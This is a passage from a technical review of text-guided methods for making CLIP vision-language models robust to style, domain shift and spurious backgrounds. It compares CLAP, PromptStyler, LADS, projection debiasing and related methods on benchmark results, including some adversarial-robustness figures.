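|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| VLCS | +6.2 | +1.0 | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| OfficeHome | +1.2 | +0.5 | −2.8 | −3.9 |
| DomainNet | +0.9 | +1.3 | −6.3 | −6.1 |

When the prompt is only the class name, most of CLAP's gain comes from VLCS, and the gain on the other three datasets averages only 1.2 points. The effect is clearest on VLCS's photographs from VOC2007, where CLAP raised accuracy from 73.9% to 84.9% with the class name alone. Plain CLIP already scored 86.1% on those photographs when the prompt included "a photo of a", and CLAP added only 0.1 points to that.

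### Does Im.Aug do harm?

Im.Aug's losses on OfficeHome and DomainNet may be due as much to the choice of α as to image augmentation. This setting is the weight on the network's correction when it classifies images. With ViT-B/16, Cai and colleagues gave Im.Aug the same α as CLAP, which was 0.2 for DomainNet, and it lost six points on that dataset. With the larger ViT-L/14, they gave it its own value, 0.03, and it gained 0.2 points on DomainNet.

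This result suggests that much of the six-point loss came from applying too large a correction. It doesn't show that Im.Aug helps on DomainNet, because a weight of 0.03 leaves CLIP's vectors almost unchanged. A fair comparison of image and text augmentation would have tuned α separately for each method on ViT-B/16 too.

### Variation between prompts

Cai and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depends on the prompt. They calculated, in percentage points, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the three prompts without noise, and the drop in accuracy when noise precedes the bare class name.

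| Dataset | Range: CLIP | Im.Aug | CLAP | Drop with noise: CLIP | Im.Aug | CLAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| OfficeHome | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| DomainNet | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Average | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

On average, CLAP more than halves the range and nearly halves the drop. But almost all of the improvement comes from PACS and VLCS, which have seven and five classes. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the range grows slightly.

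PACS and VLCS are also the only datasets for which Cai and colleagues added noise to CLAP's training prompts. They used noise of the same strength in the test, so CLAP's training partly prepared it for the test. On the other two datasets, where the training prompts had no added noise, the drop shrank by less than a point. But training with noise doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a version of CLAP trained on VLCS without it still cut the drop from 8.1 to 3.4 points. So the method makes CLIP less sensitive to wording when there are few classes, but there is little sign of this when there are many.

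### Larger encoders

Cai and colleagues repeated the zero-shot tests with two other encoders from the original CLIP family, ViT-L/14 and the convolutional ResNet50x16.

| Encoder | Prompt | CLIP | Im.Aug | CLAP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-L/14 | "a photo of a [class]" | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Bare class name | 80.9 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | Noise, then the class name | 72.3 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
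| ResNet50x16 | "a photo of a [class]" | 78.4 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| ResNet50x16 | Bare class name | 76.0 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| ResNet50x16 | Noise, then the class name | 66.3 | 69.4 | 74.4 |

CLAP's gains are about the same as before, at 0.8 and 1.0 points with the good prompt and more with the other prompts. Im.Aug, now with its own α, raises accuracy a little in every row. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 without either method adds 2.8 points with the good prompt, about three times what CLAP adds to ViT-B/16.

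CLAP can raise accuracy on one part of a dataset and lower it on another. With ResNet50x16 and the prompt "a photo of a", it raised accuracy on the LabelMe photographs in VLCS from 59.5% to 66.8% but lowered accuracy on the SUN09 photographs from 72.9% to 69.0%.

### Accuracy or robustness?

If CLAP removes style, it should help most on images whose style is furthest from ordinary photographs, which would narrow the accuracy gap between photographs and other media. Equal gains on photographs and drawings would make CLIP more accurate but not more robust to a change of medium. DomainNet is the best test of this because it is by far the largest of the four datasets and has five domains besides real photos. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 with the prompt "a photo of a [class]".

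| DomainNet domain | CLIP | Im.Aug | CLAP | CLAP's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real photos | 83.4 | 78.2 | 83.7 | +0.3 |
| Clip art | 71.3 | 63.4 | 72.8 | +1.5 |
| Paintings | 66.5 | 59.8 | 68.4 | +1.9 |
| Sketches | 63.4 | 56.4 | 64.4 | +1.0 |
| Infographics | 47.8 | 40.0 | 50.5 | +2.7 |
| Quick drawings | 14.1 | 11.8 | 14.3 | +0.2 |
| Average of the five other than photos | 52.6 | 46.3 | 54.1 | +1.5 |
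| Gap between photos and that average | 30.8 | 31.9 | 29.6 | −1.2 |

CLAP improves accuracy more on the other media than on photographs, so some of its effect is robustness in this sense. But it narrows the gap by only 1.2 points out of 30.8, or about 4%, while Im.Aug widens it by 1.1 points.

Even the 1.2-point narrowing depends on the prompt. With the bare class name, the gap narrows by 0.5 points, from 29.8 to 29.3. One possible reason is that "a photo of a" misdescribes a painting or a sketch, and CLAP may reduce the harm from the word "photo".

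Using a larger encoder again narrows the gap more than CLAP does. Plain ViT-L/14 has a gap of 27.4 points, 3.4 less than plain ViT-B/16, and CLAP reduces it to 26.1. With ResNet50x16, CLAP reduces the gap from 31.5 to 30.7.

Perfectly style-free features would not close the gap entirely, because the domains differ in more than style. Many quick drawings are hard for a person to name, and an infographic can show several objects among text and charts. Still, quick drawings are the domain where the medium differs most from a photograph, and CLAP gained only 0.2 points on them. Similarly, Kempf and colleagues found that captions that omitted the medium did not improve accuracy on quick drawings.

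CLAP did better on PACS. With the prompt "a photo of a", it raised accuracy on sketches from 88.1% to 92.3%, while accuracy on every other domain changed by at most 0.2 points. Accuracy on photographs stayed at 99.9%, so the gap between photographs and sketches shrank by more than a third, from 11.8 to 7.6 points. This is the strongest evidence that CLAP can make a model robust to a change of medium.

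The other encoders did not improve as much on the same sketches. ViT-L/14 gained 0.4 points, from 95.4% to 95.8%, and ResNet50x16 lost 0.2, from 91.8% to 91.6%. ViT-L/14 had less room to improve, but ResNet50x16 was more than eight points below 100%. α was also smaller for these encoders, so the network's correction had less influence.

On OfficeHome, with the same prompt and ViT-B/16, CLAP gained 0.2 points on real-world photos, nothing on art, 0.9 on clip art and 0.6 on product images. The gap between real-world photos and the other three domains narrowed from 9.7 points to 9.4.

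### Learning from a few labelled images

In the few-shot tests, Cai and colleagues trained linear classifiers on image features alone, using one to 32 labelled images per class. The table gives accuracy with CLIP's features and then with CLAP's, averaged over each dataset's domains. The last row repeats the zero-shot results for the prompt "a photo of a" for comparison.

| Labels per class | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
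|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84.7 → 95.0 | 59.2 → 62.7 | 52.8 → 55.1 | 32.1 → 33.6 |
| 4 | 95.0 → 97.2 | 70.8 → 76.2 | 79.5 → 80.3 | 54.8 → 55.6 |
| 8 | 96.5 → 97.6 | 72.2 → 74.6 | 86.0 → 86.5 | 61.8 → 62.2 |
| 16 | 97.4 → 97.7 | 76.9 → 80.3 | 90.5 → 90.7 | 66.6 → 66.9 |
| 32 | 98.1 → 98.1 | 80.9 → 82.7 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 71.2 → 71.2 |
| 0 (text prompt) | 96.1 → 97.2 | 82.4 → 83.4 | 82.5 → 83.0 | 57.7 → 59.0 |

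CLAP improves accuracy on PACS by ten points with one label per class, but by only 0.3 points with 16. On OfficeHome and DomainNet, the gains start smaller and also disappear as labels are added. At 32 labels per class, CLAP keeps a clear advantage only on VLCS.

This pattern makes sense if CLAP's features give more weight to what separates the classes. From one labelled dog, a classifier cannot learn whether the fur, the pose or the background makes it a dog, so features that play down pose and background will help. With 32 labelled dogs, the classifier can learn this from the labels.

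The ten-point gain has little practical value, however, because anyone who can label an image knows the class name, and a text prompt with that name does better than one labelled image. On PACS, plain zero-shot CLIP scores 96.1%, while the one-label classifier on CLAP's features scores 95.0%. On the other three datasets, one-label classifiers are at least 19 points behind plain zero-shot CLIP.

Im.Aug looks better here than in the zero-shot tests. With one label per class, it raised accuracy on all four datasets, and on OfficeHome it reached 55.7%, slightly ahead of CLAP. On DomainNet, it gained 1.1 points with one label per class but lost 6.3 points in the zero-shot test with the bare class name. The zero-shot test also applies the correction to text vectors, so Im.Aug may improve the image features while making them match the prompts less well.

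The few-shot gains probably reflect learning a familiar kind of image from few examples, rather than robustness to a distribution shift. Cai and colleagues tested the classifiers on each domain, and the scores suggest that the labelled images came from the same domain as the test images. On quick drawings, accuracy with plain CLIP features rises from 15.2% with one label to 49.4% with 32. Labelled photographs and paintings would be unlikely to produce that rise, since the ResNet-50 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on the other five domains scored about 13% on quick drawings. With 32 labels, CLAP scored 49.0% on quick drawings, slightly below plain CLIP.

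The results for VLCS are also noisy. On the LabelMe photographs, plain CLIP features gave 56.7% accuracy with four labels per class, 46.2% with eight and 59.4% with 16. More labels should not lower accuracy by ten points, so the results must depend heavily on which images were drawn.

### Few labels under a real shift

A proper few-shot test of robustness uses one kind of image for training and another for testing. CLAP has no published results of this sort, but related work on separating the factors in CLIP's features does. *Beyond DAGs* (2024) argues that, under idealised conditions, contrastive training recovers the hidden factors up to a rotation and a shift. Independent component analysis (ICA), which needs no labels or augmentation, might then undo the rotation by finding a linear change of coordinates that makes the new coordinates as independent of one another as possible.

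In the experiment, a linear classifier was trained on two labelled ImageNet photographs per class and tested on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16. For comparison, the last row gives results for plain zero-shot CLIP as tested by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
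|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two labels, CLIP's features | 45.0 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 43.9 | 26.0 |
| Two labels, after ICA | 46.6 | 40.7 | 26.7 | 49.7 | 31.5 |
| No labels, text prompt | – | 60.8 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |

The version of ICA in the table, which first applies principal component analysis (another linear change of coordinates), gained 1.6 points on ordinary ImageNet and between 2.5 and 5.8 on the shifted sets. The larger gains on the shifted sets, which test robustness, are more convincing than anything in CLAP's few-shot results.

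Both few-shot classifiers, with and without ICA, are far less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on every shifted set. Training on two photographs per class removed much of CLIP's robustness, and ICA recovered part of it. ICA is an invertible linear change of coordinates, so it removes no style information. It can only change which of the many possible classifiers a learner with few labels finds.

The gains are smaller against a stronger baseline. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, combined ICA with a fine-tuned text classifier and a mechanism that mixes image and text features. Three of the four people who developed CLAP were on the team. With a ResNet-50 and 16 labelled images per class, they compared their method with Tip-Adapter-F, which classifies an image partly by its similarity to the labelled ones:

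| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tip-Adapter-F | 65.5 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| ICA method, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 57.3 | 35.9 |
| ICA method, no fine-tuning | 63.0 | 55.4 | 36.6 |

The fine-tuned method is ahead by less than a point throughout. Fine-tuning on photographs raised accuracy on photographs by three points but again reduced it outside the training domain, by 0.7 points on sketches.

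### Adversarial attacks

Cai and colleagues report that CLAP makes zero-shot CLIP 7.6 points more accurate under a simple adversarial attack. That figure comes from an error in their main table, and the correct gain is about 2.4 points.

The evaluation used three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 steps, while the simpler fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single, larger step. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) also takes 20 steps, but works directly on the difference between the right class's score and the highest wrong-class score.

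In the main table, plain CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet under FGSM is 22.5%. The same figure appears further down as its one-shot accuracy. The appendix gives the zero-shot scores for the six domains, and they average

$$\frac{57.8 + 35.8 + 43.9 + 12.9 + 62.1 + 49.1}{6} = 43.6$$

The six one-shot scores average 22.5, so someone most likely copied that average into the zero-shot row by mistake. The zero-shot figures for Im.Aug (37.9%) and CLAP (44.2%) match the appendix. CLAP's gain on DomainNet is therefore 0.6 points, not 21.7.

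The next table shows average zero-shot accuracy over the four datasets, with the bare class name.

| Method | No attack | FGSM, as published | FGSM, corrected | PGD | CW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 77.4 | 58.2 | 63.5 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Im.Aug | 76.1 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| CLAP | 79.9 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 14.0 | 12.1 |

With the correction, Im.Aug goes from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 0.8. CLAP keeps a gain of about 2.4 points, but it gains 2.5 without any attack. FGSM lowers accuracy by 13.9 points for plain CLIP and 14.1 for CLAP, so CLAP resists the attack no better. It is more accurate under this attack because it was more accurate to begin with.

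Under the stronger attacks, every method fails on most images. Under PGD, CLAP scores 3.2% on VLCS, where random guessing would give 20%, and about 11% on OfficeHome and DomainNet. Its score on PACS is higher, at 30.8%, only because of the drawings in that dataset. CLAP gets 79.2% on sketches and 35.6% on cartoons, but 6.7% on photographs and 1.8% on art paintings. Plain CLIP shows the same order, with 75.8% on sketches and 5.7% on photographs, so accuracy depends far more on the type of picture than on the method.

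The PGD results for one-label classifiers on PACS seem to contradict this. Accuracy was 34.8% with CLIP's features and 73.4% with CLAP's, a gain of 38.6 points, compared with ten points without an attack. Under CW, however, the same CLAP classifier scored 27.0%, and its accuracy on photographs was 4.1%, compared with 69.8% under PGD.

Both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes. An image is safe only if no change within that limit causes an error, so the lower accuracy is the better measure of robustness. PGD evidently missed some errors, probably because it follows the slope of the classifier's loss, which is almost flat when the classifier is very confident. CW instead follows the difference between class scores. Under CW, CLAP's advantage on PACS is 8.1 points, slightly less than its advantage without an attack.

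The adversarial results contain two further errors. In the appendix, the VLCS rows are identical to the OfficeHome rows. Both average 57.9% for plain CLIP under FGSM, which is OfficeHome's score in the main table, so the VLCS rows are the wrong ones and the VLCS averages can't be checked. The main table's overall averages also don't match its entries. For example, CLAP's twelve zero-shot scores average 30.6%, but the table lists 32.7%. These errors don't affect the ordinary zero-shot results, where the domain scores match the averages.

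### One random seed and a tuned weight

The gain with a good prompt is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Cai and colleagues trained with a single random seed and don't report how much the results vary from run to run.

*Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* (2025) includes results for PromptTA, which also adapts CLIP without labelled images from other domains. With ViT-B/16, PromptTA's standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points on VLCS and at most 0.1 on the other three datasets. If CLAP is about as stable, gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

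Temperature and network width matter somewhat more on VLCS. With the prompt "a photo of a", CLAP's gain there ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 points across the settings tested. The gain was highest with the settings used in the main experiments, as it was with the bare class name.

Cai and colleagues list the values of the weight α for each dataset and encoder but don't explain how they chose them. CLAP improved average accuracy on all four datasets with all three encoders, but this is weaker evidence of a real effect than it appears if they used the test images to choose α. Setting α to zero returns plain CLIP, so a search over α on the test images would find either a small average gain or no change, even for a useless network. In CLAP's favour, one value of α had to work for all four prompts.

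On VLCS, the exact value of α hardly changes average accuracy, but it changes which photographs the model classifies correctly. With the bare class name as the prompt, raising α from about 0.03 to 10 increased accuracy on LabelMe from 66.5% to 72.1% and reduced it on SUN09 from 77.9% to 72.8%. It is not obvious why a correction that removed only style would improve accuracy on one set of photographs and reduce it on another.

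### Independent tests

No other research group appears to have published a re-run of CLAP or Im.Aug as of early December 2026. A re-run would take little work, because the code and archived results are on GitHub and training CLAP takes less than an hour. Jiang and colleagues cite CLAP but do not include it in their comparisons, and neither do Chen and colleagues, who worked on the same four datasets.

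Others have at least confirmed the baseline, so CLAP's gains don't come from comparison with an unusually weak version of plain CLIP. For zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 79.6%, against 79.7% in the CLAP paper, with a difference of at most 0.4 points on any dataset. For ViT-L/14 with the bare class name, the scores in *BatStyler* (2025) are within 1.2 points of the CLAP paper's on each dataset.

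The baselines agree closely, so CLAP's 80.6% can reasonably be compared with the results that Chen and colleagues report for other methods that use no labelled training images. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which adjusts the prompt separately for each test image, reached 80.8%. Chen and colleagues' own method, DoP, which learns a set of artificial style words and then refines the best-fitting one for each image, reached 82.0%. So CLAP is not the most accurate way to improve zero-shot CLIP on these datasets.

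CLAP is one of the fastest methods to run, though, because its small network adds almost no time to plain CLIP. On PACS, plain CLIP took 6 milliseconds per image, DoP 171 and TPT 463. The accuracy ranking changes with the encoder. With ViT-L/14, DoP fell 3.5 points below plain CLIP on VLCS, which reduced its average to 83.3%, the same as CLAP's.

Nobody seems to have tested CLAP with newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, or on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A or ImageNetV2. Success on the four usual datasets would not guarantee success on these ImageNet test sets. *BatStyler* reports results for DPStyler, another method that adapts CLIP without training images from the test datasets. With one encoder, DPStyler beat zero-shot CLIP with the bare class name by about two points on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet and by more than four on VLCS. But it scored lower than CLIP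 on ImageNet-R (57.4% against 58.8%) and slightly lower on ImageNet-Sketch (32.2% against 32.4%).

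## Generating, removing or naming styles with text

CLAP uses CLIP's text encoder to train a correction. To handle changes of style, researchers have also used text to generate training examples in many styles, to find and remove style directions, and to name an image's background or medium in the prompts. Generating and removing styles both aim to make predictions independent of style, while naming a style works only if the features contain information about it.

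### PromptStyler: a classifier trained on invented styles

Cho, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *PromptStyler*, trained an image classifier without using any images. The method has five steps:

1. Create a made-up style word S, with a random word vector, and put it in the prompt "a S style of a".
2. Adjust the word vector for 100 training steps with the text encoder frozen, then start on the next word, until there are 80.
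3. Combine every style word with every class name, as in "a S style of a dog", and encode the results. The seven classes in PACS give 560 text vectors.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from these vectors.
5. Apply the classifier to image vectors.

Two losses guide the second step. Write **a**<sub>i</sub> for the vector of "a S style of a" with style word *i*, **b**<sub>im</sub> for the same prompt followed by class name *m*, and **c**<sub>m</sub> for the bare class name, all scaled to length 1. For *N* classes, the losses for word *i* are

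$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j<i}\big|\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}_j\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{b}_{im}\cdot\mathbf{c}_m)}{\sum_{n}\exp(\mathbf{b}_{im}\cdot\mathbf{c}_n)}$$

The style loss is zero when the new style is at right angles to all earlier ones. The content loss keeps "a S style of a dog" closer to "dog" than to the other class names. Without this loss, a style word could drift towards the meaning of "cat" and give the classifier wrongly labelled examples.

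The table shows accuracy in percent with ViT-B/16. Plain CLIP uses the prompt "a photo of a [class]". The last row gives the scores that *Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* lists for PromptStyler.

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain CLIP | 96.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 57.7 | 79.6 |
| PromptStyler, original scores | 97.2 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 59.4 | 80.8 |
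| PromptStyler, later scores | 96.8 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 56.7 | 79.8 |

PromptStyler gains 1.2 points on average in the original scores, slightly more than CLAP. In the later scores, it gains 0.2 points on average and does worse than plain CLIP on OfficeHome and DomainNet. If the later scores come from a re-run, most of the improvement did not replicate.

Even the original scores show little added robustness to a change of medium on DomainNet. In Cho and colleagues' supplement, accuracy rose by 1.7 points both on real photos and on average across the other five domains, so the gap between them stayed at 31.2 points. Infographics gained 3.2 points, but quick drawings lost 0.7. The results on PACS are better, as they were for CLAP. Accuracy on sketches rose from 88.2% to 92.3% with ViT-B/16, though it stayed at 95.5% with ViT-L/14.

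With a ResNet-50, plain CLIP averages 72.3%. Random style words gave 72.8%, and training the words raised this to 74.7%. Replacing ArcFace, a classification loss that enforces a margin between classes, with an ordinary loss lowered the trained-word result to 73.7%.

PromptStyler did poorly on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations where the animals are often small and hard to see. It raised the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 23.8% to 30.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on photographs from the dataset's other locations reached 48.0%. Cho and colleagues suspect that such pictures differ too much from CLIP's training data. Inventing styles cannot teach CLIP to find animals it does not already recognise.

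Several methods have since built on PromptStyler. *DPStyler* (2024) generates new style words during classifier training instead of learning them beforehand, and adds a module to remove style from the features. According to *BatStyler*, PromptStyler's styles become less diverse and its training slower as the number of classes grows, so *BatStyler* loosens the content constraint.

### LADS: moving photographs towards a described style

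*Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) introduces LADS, a method for users who have labelled images in one style but expect to encounter another. The user describes both styles, for example as "a photo of a [class]" and "a painting of a [class]". A small network *f* then learns to turn the vector of a photograph into one that a painting of the same object might have.

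For an image vector **u** and the two text vectors for its class, the alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(f(\mathbf{u})-\mathbf{u},\;\mathbf{t}_{\text{painting}}-\mathbf{t}_{\text{photo}}\big)$$

The alignment loss trains a network, *f*, to move image vectors in the same direction that the text vector moves when "painting" replaces "photo". With this loss alone, the network lost information about the class, so a second loss trains it to keep the class recognisable to CLIP. After training *f*, Dunlap and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the original and altered vectors together.

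They trained LADS on photographs of 200 bird species, using CLIP's ViT-L, and tested it on both photographs and paintings. Accuracy is in percent.

| Classifier | Photographs | Paintings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP, prompts for both media | 61.9 | 54.4 |
| Linear classifier on photographs | 85.9 | 64.3 |
| The same, starting from CLIP's text vectors | 86.1 | 65.1 |
| LADS | 86.1 | 66.2 |

Most of LADS's improvement over zero-shot CLIP comes from the labelled photographs. On paintings, LADS scores 1.1 points higher than the better of the two ordinary classifiers.

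LADS can also do worse than using no labels. In a test on 40 DomainNet classes, with sketches as the training images, it scored below zero-shot CLIP's 96.0% on the other three media. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) gives an example of the underlying problem. Training a linear classifier on photographs raised accuracy on photographs from 91.3% to 96.8% but lowered it on sculptures from 82.1% to 74.4%.

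Still, changing the vectors seems to work better than changing the pixels. Dunlap and colleagues took 1,000 of the vectors that LADS trains on and found the most similar test image for each. That image had the intended medium 85% of the time and the right class 87% of the time. When they instead used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in the new style, the figures were 69% and 77%.

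LADS needs a separate network for each new style and works only for styles that words can describe. Dunlap and colleagues advise against using it where CLIP recognises the classes or styles poorly. *LARE* (2024) replaces LADS's single altered vector with a region of possible vectors, to cover more variation within a style. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* uses GPT-3.5 to list the possible styles, so the user doesn't have to predict them.

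### Removing a direction from the features

Text can also identify what to remove. Removing attention heads requires someone to inspect the network and choose them, but a projection needs only prompts that describe the unwanted property. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, encoded descriptions of land and water backgrounds and made these vectors the columns of a matrix *A*. They then multiplied the class prompts' vectors by

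$$P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

For a single direction **v** of length 1, this subtracts (**t** · **v**)**v** from the text vector **t**. The image vectors do not need the same treatment because **u** · (*P*<sub>0</sub>**t**) = (*P*<sub>0</sub>**u**) · **t**, so the part of an image vector along **v** no longer affects its score.

Class names seem to imply backgrounds. The prompt for landbirds had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the land description and 0.66 to the water description, while the prompt for waterbirds had 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water.

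Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, automated the choice of directions with a method called RoboShot. They ask a language model for spurious differences between the classes, encode answers such as "water background" and "land background", and remove the direction between the two resulting vectors from the image vector. They also ask for real differences, such as beak length, and amplify the corresponding directions.

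### A projection in two dimensions

Adila and colleagues use a small example to show how removal can correct an error. The first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. A landbird on water has the vector (0.7, 0.3). The prompt "landbird" has the vector (−0.4, 0.6), where the first coordinate is negative because the word implies land, and "waterbird" has the vector (0.4, −0.6).

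The table extends the example to four cases, without rescaling the vectors to length 1. Each score is the dot product of the image vector and a prompt vector.

| Direction removed | Image vector afterwards | "landbird" | "waterbird" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | (0.70, 0.30) | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) | (0.00, 0.30) | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.02, 0.22) | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | (0.004, −0.009) | −0.007 | 0.007 |

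Without a projection, the water makes the model misclassify the bird as a "waterbird". Removing a direction that encodes only the background corrects the prediction and leaves the bird's coordinate at 0.30.

The direction (0.9, 0.1) overlaps slightly with the type of bird. Projection subtracts about 0.80 times this direction, which removes 0.72 from the water coordinate and 0.08 from the landbird coordinate. The answer is still correct, but the image has lost more than a quarter of the information that identifies the bird. If the direction is (0.9, 0.4) instead, projection subtracts 0.31 from the landbird coordinate, which was only 0.30, and the error returns.

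The loss is large because the background is prominent. The water accounts for most of what the projection subtracts, but the subtraction is along a tilted direction, so it also removes some of the information about the bird. Real text descriptions will often be tilted in this way, since words such as "lake" occur more often in captions about ducks than in captions about sparrows.

Chuang and colleagues address such errors with a calibration step. They write pairs of prompts that name the same bird on different backgrounds, and look for a matrix *P* close to *P*<sub>0</sub> that gives both members of a pair nearly the same vector:

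$$\min_P\; \|P-P_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\|P\mathbf{z}_i-P\mathbf{z}_j\|^2$$

Here *S* is the set of pairs, **z**<sub>i</sub> and **z**<sub>j</sub> are the two text vectors in a pair, and λ is 1,000. The solution has an exact formula, so it requires no training.

### Results on Waterbirds

The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after each method, on the worst of the four bird and background combinations and on the whole test set.

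| Method | Encoder | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Projection | ResNet-50 | 39.6 → 48.1 | 77.3 → 83.6 |
| Projection with calibration | ResNet-50 | 39.6 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 78.7 |
| Projection with calibration | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 → 68.8 | 84.4 → 84.5 |
| RoboShot | ViT-B/32 | 27.9 → 54.4 | 80.7 → 82.0 |
| RoboShot | ViT-L/14 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 88.7 → 79.9 |
| RoboShot | ALIGN | 50.3 → 41.0 | 72.0 → 50.9 |

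Calibration accounts for most of the gain with the ResNet-50. The same comparison can't be made for ViT-L/14. Chuang and colleagues list 61.4% for projection alone, but that figure and the average beside it are identical to their ResNet-50 results on a different dataset, one of celebrity faces. One of the two entries is probably a copying error, and an ablation repeats the ResNet-50 figure.

RoboShot's results are less consistent. With ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points but lowered average accuracy by nine, and with ALIGN it lowered both. Its results also depend on which language model makes the suggestions. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% using ChatGPT but 32.4% using Flan-T5, a smaller model.

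Baseline scores differ too much between papers to compare their methods. Plain ViT-L/14 scores 45.3% on the worst group in one of these papers and 27.3% in the other, while *PRISM* (2025), which learns a projection guided by a language model, reports 36.4% for the same model. Differences in prompts may explain part of this. A method that reaches 60% from a low baseline may have improved the model more than one that reaches 65% from a high baseline.

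Most newer methods no longer use a fixed projection. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that linear projections distort the arrangement of CLIP's features. They describe TIE, a 2025 method that shifts image vectors along directions given by spurious prompts. Their own method leaves the vectors unchanged and lowers an image's similarity to a prompt such as "a waterbird on land" if the image is far from typical examples of that group. It needs reference images for every combination of bird and background, so it is "zero-shot" only in the sense that it doesn't train the model.

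Other recent work also reports large gains. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that splitting the features into 50 concepts and dropping those for the background improved accuracy on the worst group by 22.6%. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports an average improvement of 32.3 points over plain CLIP across the encoders it tested. But Waterbirds is artificial, and gains on it are probably larger than in practice, since backgrounds explained only part of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal's natural photographs.

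### Spurious Feature Eraser: tuning the prompt for each image

A direction derived from text may not match the way a background changes an image vector. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, avoid this problem by using the test image itself:

1. Take parts of the image that should not decide the class, such as the background, cut out with a segmentation model, or four patches from the corners.
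2. Adjust the word vectors of "a photo of a" until CLIP gives every class the same probability on these parts.
3. Classify the whole image with the adjusted prompt.

The loss in the second step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If CLIP sees only a lake and answers "waterbird" with 90% confidence, the divergence from an even split is

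$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

It falls to zero when both classes have a probability of 50%. The difference between the two class vectors is then at right angles to the vector of the lake. A projection is meant to achieve the same thing, but here the direction comes from the image instead of a description.

Ma and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32:

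| Method | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain CLIP | 40.0 | 67.7 |
| Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Background masked out | 51.5 | 72.0 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| Spurious Feature Eraser | 65.3 | 78.2 |

TPT tunes the prompt so that the model gives confident, consistent answers across crops of the image. If the model is most confident on a crop of the lake, TPT reinforces the error.

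Spurious Feature Eraser did better than masking, although both used the same segmentation model. The extra gain may not come only from ignoring the background, because on Waterbirds the method also trained the prompt so that the model gave confident answers on randomly altered versions of the foreground. With BLIP-2, another vision-language model, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 28.2% to 34.7% but lowered average accuracy by two points.

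For difficult classes from three sets of ordinary photographs, the method used patches and similar images from other datasets instead of a segmented background. It raised average accuracy on these classes from 25.8% to 40.5%, compared with 37.9% for RoboShot. A follow-up, *BiPrompt* (2026), adjusts both the visual and textual sides and reports 42.4%.

### PerceptionCLIP: naming the context

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) puts style into the prompt instead of removing it. It first estimates the context of an image, such as its background or medium, then picks the class that fits best given that context.

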